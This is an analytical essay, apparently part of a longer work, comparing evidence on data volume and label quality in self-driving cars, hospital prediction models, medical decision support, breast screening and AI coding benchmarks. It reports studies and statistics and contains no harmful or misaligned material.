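When a safety driver takes the wheel, engineers learn of a situation that the software may have been about to get wrong. Nervous drivers sometimes take over needlessly, but engineers can replay the scene in simulation with the software in control and see whether the car hits anything. They can then vary the scene, for example by making a cyclist arrive a second earlier or the road wetter, to create thousands of automatically scored tests from one intervention.

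The score's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones. If simulated pedestrians step aside more readily than real pedestrians do, the software can learn to drive too aggressively without ever hitting anyone in the simulation.

### Does better prediction make a better driver?

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this approach improves with scale. Waymo's team used 447,000 hours of driving by its safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, and left out all the miles that software had driven. By comparison, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice (*The data black hole at the center of AI*). Each training example used five seconds of a scene as input and the next 11 as the prediction target. A new example started every 1.5 seconds, so each 30-second clip yielded about nine, for a total of 541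 million.

They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The prediction error *L* fell with the amount of computing *C* according to

L = aC^b + L∞,

where *b* is negative and *L*∞ is the error that remains however much computing the developer adds. With ten times the computing, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and so used far more of the budget on data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because uncommon situations take many examples to learn.

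The error had begun to level off at the largest budgets. This may be because road users are unpredictable beyond a certain point, but the team also suggests that the limited dataset or missing details about the scene could explain it.

Good prediction doesn't guarantee good driving, because a small mistake can put a car in a situation that no human driver in the logs encountered. Several earlier studies had found that the two weren't correlated. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore gave their models a little extra training to follow a route, then tested their driving in 30-second simulated scenes. The number of failures fell with scale along a similar curve, so better prediction did lead to better driving, at least in simulation.

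A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Penalising slow progress prevents a car from passing by staying still. But it also makes the human driver the standard, so a car could fail for rightly waiting longer. The study is good evidence that larger models and more recorded driving together bring software closer to competent human driving, but it doesn't measure how often that software would crash on real roads.

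### How many miles would prove it

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much real driving it would take to show that autonomous cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The human rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death must be about

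3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million.

Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the remaining distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies during those miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the miles resemble those used to calculate the human death rate and that the car's software stays the same throughout. Even then, the result would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. A company would need more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of proving a car 20% safer.

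Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock had in mind in early July. But the total doesn't yet provide the proof the two wanted, because it combines many versions of the software and includes no freeway miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* also reports that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

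### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's evidence is strong for crashes that injure people, which are much more common than crashes that kill them. The table compares Waymo's crashes up to June 2026 with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human figures as exact.

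| Crashes involving | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

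Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes. Waymo's rate for these is only 48% below the human rate, compared with 96% below for collisions at intersections. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of these another driver may have run into the back of the Waymo car. But a car that brakes without good reason is also more likely to be hit from behind, and the totals don't show how often that happened.

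The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, the research institute of American car insurers. IIHS studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and estimated which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless miles.

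Critics question what the comparison with human drivers proves. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human drives an older car, so the figures may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared Waymo's insurance claims with those of drivers in the latest cars. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, says that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

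Empty cars could also make Waymo look safer than it is, because they have nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. In the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But this can't explain why crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. Waymo seems to be safer than the average driver on these streets, though how much safer depends on the comparison.

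### Tesla's much larger collection

Tesla should be far ahead if miles mattered most. Electrek reports that customers' cars had covered 10 billion miles with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. That is about 37 times Waymo's driverless total. Elon Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough for cars to drive unsupervised, then raised the target to 10 billion.

Tesla's supervised record is one major collision per 5.3 million miles, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver, which would be 88% fewer. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, rejects this comparison, partly because the average American car is more than 12 years old. Tesla's *Article 39* has a fairer one, with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic braking. Against those cars, the reduction was between 40 and 69%.

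Even the smaller figure measures the software and the driver supervising it together. If the software steers towards a cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the trip ends without a collision. Drivers can also choose when to use the software, so the miles it drives may differ from the miles they drive themselves.

Tesla's robotaxis give more direct evidence, but much less of it. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla started removing the monitors in January 2026. By July, it had driven just 380,000 miles without them (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026), a distance Waymo covers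 in about a day.

Tesla's cars had driven 3.11 million driverless miles by mid-October, and the company reported no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, disputes the injury claim in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, which counts 24 driverless crashes in federal filings up to September, including one that put somebody in hospital.

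One or two injury crashes in 3.11 million miles would be far fewer than the roughly ten that average drivers would have on the Austin streets Waymo uses. But Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to small areas and low speeds, where people would presumably crash less too. Across all 43 robotaxi crash reports, with and without monitors, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Tesla's lack of serious-injury crashes is almost no evidence either way, because human drivers on Waymo's Austin streets would have only about 0.5 over that distance.

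The two companies even mean different things by a driverless mile. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* relays Electrek's finding that remote operators were driving Tesla's cars in five of the crashes. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators take over. Waymo told a US senator that its remote staff advise the software but don't drive. Tesla has also been less open than Waymo. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information.

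| | Waymo | Tesla, supervised | Tesla robotaxi, no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 271.3 million miles | 10 billion miles | 3.11 million miles |
| Human help | Remote advice | An owner at the wheel | Remote operators can drive |
| Roads | City streets | City streets and highways | Mostly slow streets in small areas |
| Main published result | Crash rates against local drivers | Major collisions against the US average | A claim of no injuries |

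### Sensors, maps and easier roads

Tesla's slower progress doesn't prove that its data was useless, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. DSHR (2026) reports that Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov thinks cameras alone can't reach Waymo's level of safety. He has a commercial interest in that view, but the reasoning is sensible. If a camera can't make out a pedestrian against a low sun, more recordings from the same camera may not help, but a second kind of sensor provides new information.

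Maps and operating limits make Waymo's task easier too. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so they don't have to work out a junction's permanent layout on arrival. The cities in Waymo's crash figures also have no significant snowfall. Tesla's supervised software has a harder problem because it has to handle almost any road its customers choose.

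These differences also make it hard to say how much of Waymo's success comes from data. Waymo's scaling study is the cleanest evidence that training on more driving helps, because it held the sensors and type of model constant, but it took place in simulation. Tesla's experience rules out the simplest version of the optimists' claim. Its ten billion miles of domain data did not, by themselves, produce a driverless service on the scale of Waymo's, even though Waymo had collected far fewer miles.

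### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work for about five years, gave a rule of thumb for why impressive demonstrations take so long to become dependable products. Under this rule, which he called the march of nines, each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. Going from 99% to 99.9%, for example, takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%.

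Suppose a prototype makes a dangerous mistake every ten miles. To reduce that to one every five million miles, it would have to become 500,000 times more reliable, which is between five and six more nines, or tenfold improvements. If each took two years, the total would be more than a decade. Waymo started in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public 11 years later.

Karpathy's rule is an engineer's impression that has not been measured. If anything, it underestimates the data needed. A developer who wants 100 examples of a failure can find them in 100,000 miles of driving if it happens every 1,000 miles, but needs 100 million miles if it happens every million. Each additional nine therefore takes about ten times as much driving to find the same number of failures. The work per nine can stay constant only if larger fleets, better simulation and automatic log searches reduce the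 work of finding each failure to about a tenth of what it was for the previous nine.

### What contracts and strategies lack

More data, together with better sensors and extensive engineering, made self-driving cars more reliable because developers could recognise failures and replay them. Developers also had many years for this work, and they restricted the cars to places where the software had worked reliably.

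Contract review could copy some of this. A developer could start with confidentiality agreements under one state's law, much as Waymo started with one city, and expand only when the results were good. A lawyer could act as the safety driver, with each correction marking a possible failure. But the corrections would remain opinions, because nobody can rerun the next three years of the client's business with a deleted clause left in, as engineers can rerun a scene after a safety driver takes over and look for a collision. A simulator would need to predict how the other company and a court would behave, and there are few records to build it from.

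Strategy lacks nearly all of these conditions. Luck makes a failure hard to recognise, and the company can't replay its decision. It also can't easily keep to familiar circumstances, because competitors and customers keep changing them. Studying more companies doesn't make the results of a five-year plan arrive sooner, whereas a fleet of 10,000 cars can gather decades of driving experience in a day.

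## Evidence from medicine

Hospitals keep enormous numbers of records, but much of the content is orders, diagnoses and bills written by people who had already formed an opinion about the patient. A car's sensors, by contrast, register a collision whether or not anyone expects it. Treatment can also hide the outcome, as when a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat a patient before the predicted sepsis develops.

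### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only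 about one alert in eight was right. It still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combines three outside evaluations, covering 922,754 cases, and gives an average of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, but Michigan's poor result was not an exception.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the model's poor performance to how Epic labelled sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. But "clinicians miss sepsis", as Singh points out, and an alarm is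 most useful in those cases. He criticises Epic's definition as having little clinical meaning, but doesn't accuse the company of miscalculating.

The model could also use some of the clinicians' actions, because antibiotic orders were among its inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on these actions. They gradually excluded the later predictions from a set of 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

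| Predictions counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were right, and about 5% of all patients had sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked as well. This row matters most in practice because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered tests or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

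Hospitals also know less about a patient early in the stay, which explains part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its score fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further.

A model can do well on the usual test without learning anything about disease. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 45 of them and for 155 of the others. A model that looked only at whether a doctor had ordered a culture would have an AUC of 0.87. Before doctors ordered any cultures, it would rate every patient the same, and its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. Training it on ten million more records would only confirm that patients who have blood cultures often have sepsis. A contract-review model could similarly come to rely on lawyers' notes on the draft if its inputs included them.

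Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that hospitals with other ways of working had published evidence of benefits to patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found some such evidence in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department. Showing the original model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner, and those patients spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. A model that predicts sepsis poorly can apparently still be useful as a reminder, at least in a busy department that sees many sepsis cases.

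### What changed in the second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. The company replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, switched to a more flexible type of model, and let each hospital train or adjust the model on its own patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model. The range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the team counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. In the cases the model caught, its typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system.

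More data doesn't explain the improvement, because the local version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, learned from about 250,000 encounters, compared with 405,000 for the original. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the local version scored 0.89. Excluding predictions made after clinicians had ordered blood cultures or antibiotics didn't change the score, but excluding those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test that is often the earliest sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75. The hospitals hid the scores from clinicians during the evaluation, so the alarm couldn't influence the orders that later defined sepsis.

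Local records may not have been essential either. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used the revised model without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston and measured 0.86. But they think this figure overstates the model's performance. Like many evaluations, theirs used one score per patient, and for patients with sepsis it took the highest score from the hours just before onset. A doctor looking at an alert doesn't know whether the patient is in those hours. When the team instead tested the model's hourly predictions of whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the figure fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

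The new label also has faults. Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everybody missed is labelled as not having it. Its onset times are also late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that predicted this onset time perfectly could still give its warning after a good doctor would have started treatment.

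None of these evaluations measured whether the revised model saved lives. It clearly predicts better than the original, but Epic changed the label, the model type and the use of local data all at once, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A study of another medical algorithm did isolate the effect of the label. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker patients cost more.

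The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a white patient. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that enrolling people according to their illnesses would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

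More records of the same kind would have made this worse for some patients. Suppose two people each need $10,000 of care next year, but one can get only $7,000 of it. The programme enrols anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. The table shows each person's chance of being enrolled if the model's errors follow a bell curve and more data reduces their typical size.

| Typical error of the prediction | Patient who gets all the care they need | Patient who gets $7,000 of it |
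|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 63% | 25% |
| $1,000 | 84% | 2% |
| Almost nothing | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

Both patients need the same amount of care, but the accurate model almost never enrols the second, while the inaccurate model sometimes does by chance.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same records with the same inputs, changing only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The product's manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. A version it developed with the researchers, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced the bias by 84%.

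The new label is still a proxy, because a person who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer illnesses on record. To make the change, somebody had to notice that the programme was meant to target need rather than cost, then find a closer measure of need in data the health system already had. This didn't require new patients or a new kind of record.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Language models raise a different problem, because doctors can judge their advice immediately but its effects on patients' health may take much longer to appear. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult using both doctors' judgments and patients' health. The tool is used by Penda's clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of training and a year's internship. It reads their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They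 must look at a red warning but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool over nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers. Doctors who didn't know which group a visit came from reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

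The tool ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that nobody had retrained on Penda's records. Penda gave it instructions, guideline summaries and a few examples of each kind of warning. Its staff then spent months adjusting when warnings appeared and persuading clinicians to act on them. In the first month, before the main effort to persuade clinicians, treatment errors were only 4% lower. This supports the view that a good general model may not need much domain data, at least when it advises a person who makes the final decision.

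The benefit to patients is less clear. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the clinics had this information for fewer than 40% of visits.

The published reductions imply that the reviewing doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, yet around 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call said they felt better. Many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does, and some real errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic, don't make the patient feel worse within eight days. The reviewers were also judging notes, so a clinician could score better partly by writing down more. Nor did the reviewers agree closely with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and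 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of reviewers scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error.

Two OpenAI models also graded the notes in the study. Their grades showed treatment errors falling by 19 to 22%, compared with 13% in the doctors' grades. A developer who relied on AI graders would therefore have reported a larger improvement. The models may have detected improvements that the doctors missed, or their criteria for good notes may have been similar to GPT-4o's.

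A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, then used patients' health as its main measure. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and for 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians again made better decisions and that the tool was safe.

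The trial doesn't rule out an effect on health. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need roughly 28,000 patients in each group to detect a 16% cut in failures, from 2% to about 1.7%, and this one had fewer than 5,000. A 14-day measure also misses some of the benefits that matter most. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch a baby's heart defect. She says she would normally have sent the child home, and the child might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

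Doctors' opinions were clear within weeks, but they didn't directly measure whether patients' health improved, and the patients' results were too rare and too early to settle that. Fewer errors probably do lead to better health in the long run. But an improvement in an early indicator doesn't prove it, since the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats also raised the death rate.

### Breast screening has a better label

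Breast screening gives AI much better feedback. If a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram, a biopsy can usually show within weeks whether it is cancer. If the radiologist misses a cancer, it will often grow until the woman or a doctor finds it. These are called interval cancers because they are found between two rounds of screening. National registers record them, so even mammograms that radiologists passed as healthy eventually receive a label. This avoids much of the selective labels problem that a bank faces with rejected applicants.

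The largest test so far is the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read those with a low or moderate score, two read those with the highest score, and the system marked suspicious areas for them. Transpara's developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. *The Lancet* published the trial's two-year results in January 2026.

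| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they didn't raise more false alarms. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test because they are the ones that screening missed, and there were 12% fewer of them with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore achieved its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but it can't establish that AI reduced the number of interval cancers.

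This is a much more convincing success than either sepsis model, but a radiologist still read every mammogram, and all the women were in one country. The trial also hasn't shown whether fewer of them will die of breast cancer, and finding out would take many more years.

### Which difference mattered?

The table puts the five systems side by side.

| System | Data from the field | Label | Wait for the label | Result |
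|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, original | About 405,000 encounters | Poor: billing codes, timed by clinicians' actions | Days | No better than chance before clinicians acted |
| Epic sepsis model, revised | About 250,000 encounters at one hospital group | Fair: clinical criteria that still depend on treatment | Hours or days | Good ranking of patients, many false alerts |
| Cost algorithm | Large insurance and health records | Exact, but for cost instead of need | A year | Accurate costs, unfair selection |
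| AI Consult | Guidelines and a few examples | No training on local labels | Not applicable | Fewer errors according to doctors, unclear effect on health |
| Breast screening | Over 200,000 examinations | Good: biopsy and follow-up | Weeks to two years | More cancers found with less work |

In these cases, success tracked label quality more closely than the amount of data. The breast-screening system used about half as many examples as the original sepsis model, and the revised sepsis model, using fewer local records, did better than the original. The delay before outcomes were known seems to have mattered surprisingly little. The best result came from the field with the longest wait, probably because tumours look much the same from one decade to the next, so developers could train on old images with known outcomes. A company's old strategies go out of date much faster as training data.

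Five cases can't prove this. They are well known partly because they make good lessons, and they differ in many other ways. For example, a tumour is often visible in the image the system receives, while the first hours of a hospital stay may contain hardly any sign of sepsis. The results aren't on a common scale. AI Consult also worked reasonably well without any labels from its own clinics, presumably because GPT-4o had already learned a lot of medicine elsewhere.

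The cost-algorithm experiment is stronger evidence than the whole table, because the researchers kept the patients and inputs the same and changed only the label. This change nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. However, the experiment covered one algorithm at one health system, and the better label was already in the records. For contract review, a developer might search years of files and find only other lawyers' opinions.

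## Evidence from software, research and office work

Programming and office work test the optimists' claim more directly than medicine does, because AI companies have spent heavily on expert tasks and graders for both. The two also differ in feedback. A programmer can run tests that check part of the work, while a freelance designer's main feedback is whether the client accepts the result.

### Code that passes its tests

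Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request. One of the project's maintainers reads it and decides whether to merge it into the program. Tests can show whether the code works, but the maintainer also wants it to be readable, documented and easy to change later.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports an early comparison between whether AI-written code passes tests and whether it is fit to merge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers read 15 of its changes and judged none of them fit to merge. The four that passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs each, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

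That study was small and tested an old model, and the researchers did the judging themselves. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects judged 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed its tests.

The maintainers also judged 47 changes that people had written and that their projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of these, which gives an idea of how much such verdicts vary. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests.

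Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy. Others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the original problem, so the tests had missed the kinds of faults they were supposed to catch.

The study doesn't establish a limit on what models can do, because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. It also offers some support for the optimists' view, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. But when METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. There is good evidence that tests overstate the code's usefulness, but only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

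### When the tests are wrong

After OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder set of tasks called SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed all 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken.

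Some tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Others covered too little and accepted incomplete solutions. The engineers named poor coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The AI reviewers therefore seem to have been worst at spotting tests that accept incomplete solutions.

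These counts make the 80.3% score look odd. A model with that score passed about 587 tasks. If 249 were broken, only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If 200 were broken, it must have passed at least 56. On those tasks, it may have matched an unstated requirement by luck, reproduced the project's real code from memory, or received credit for an incomplete solution. A pass on a broken task is weak evidence that the model did the work properly.

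Developers who turn old pull requests into training tasks can easily reproduce the same faults, and collecting ten times as many tasks would produce ten times as many faulty ones. Paying engineers to inspect the tests is a much better use of money, because an engineer can run the code, read the instructions and find out whether a test is fair. A lawyer inspecting a rubric for contract reviews has no equivalent way to settle whether a missing criterion matters.

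### What happens after the code is written

A change that a maintainer approves can still cause trouble later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year.

By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. In a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same months, the increase attributed to AI was 1.46-fold. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into more of them. The share that got merged fell from 91% to 85%, while the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same.

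A steady revert rate is encouraging, but someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and humans were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32/11). The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

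He and colleagues also found no sign that AI-written changes led to extra bug fixes within two weeks. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss slower problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. Adopting it brought a gain of about 44% in newer projects but only 12% in those begun before 2022, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

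The loss of human review also affects training data. Records of which code changes people merged can serve as domain data, much like the acceptances that Cursor collects, but a merge is a useful label only if someone examined the change. If developers increasingly approve AI code without comment, these records will provide less information about the code's quality.

Reviews are often missing elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research, the typical review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. That difference disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor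 similar weight, so a few prolific people may account for it.

Software that passes review may still never reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. For those who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output rose by very different amounts on different measures.

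| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. How easily one can replace the other is called the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a formula with that elasticity is

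Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and *Y* is what comes out of the stage. Start with both inputs at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, while an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but they make clear why more data on writing code might add little when people are busy reviewing it. Data that helped a model review code reliably would be worth much more.

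The number of releases doesn't measure quality either. Developers published more new apps in most of the four marketplaces the team examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take time to find them. The study also leaves out most of the software companies write for their own use.

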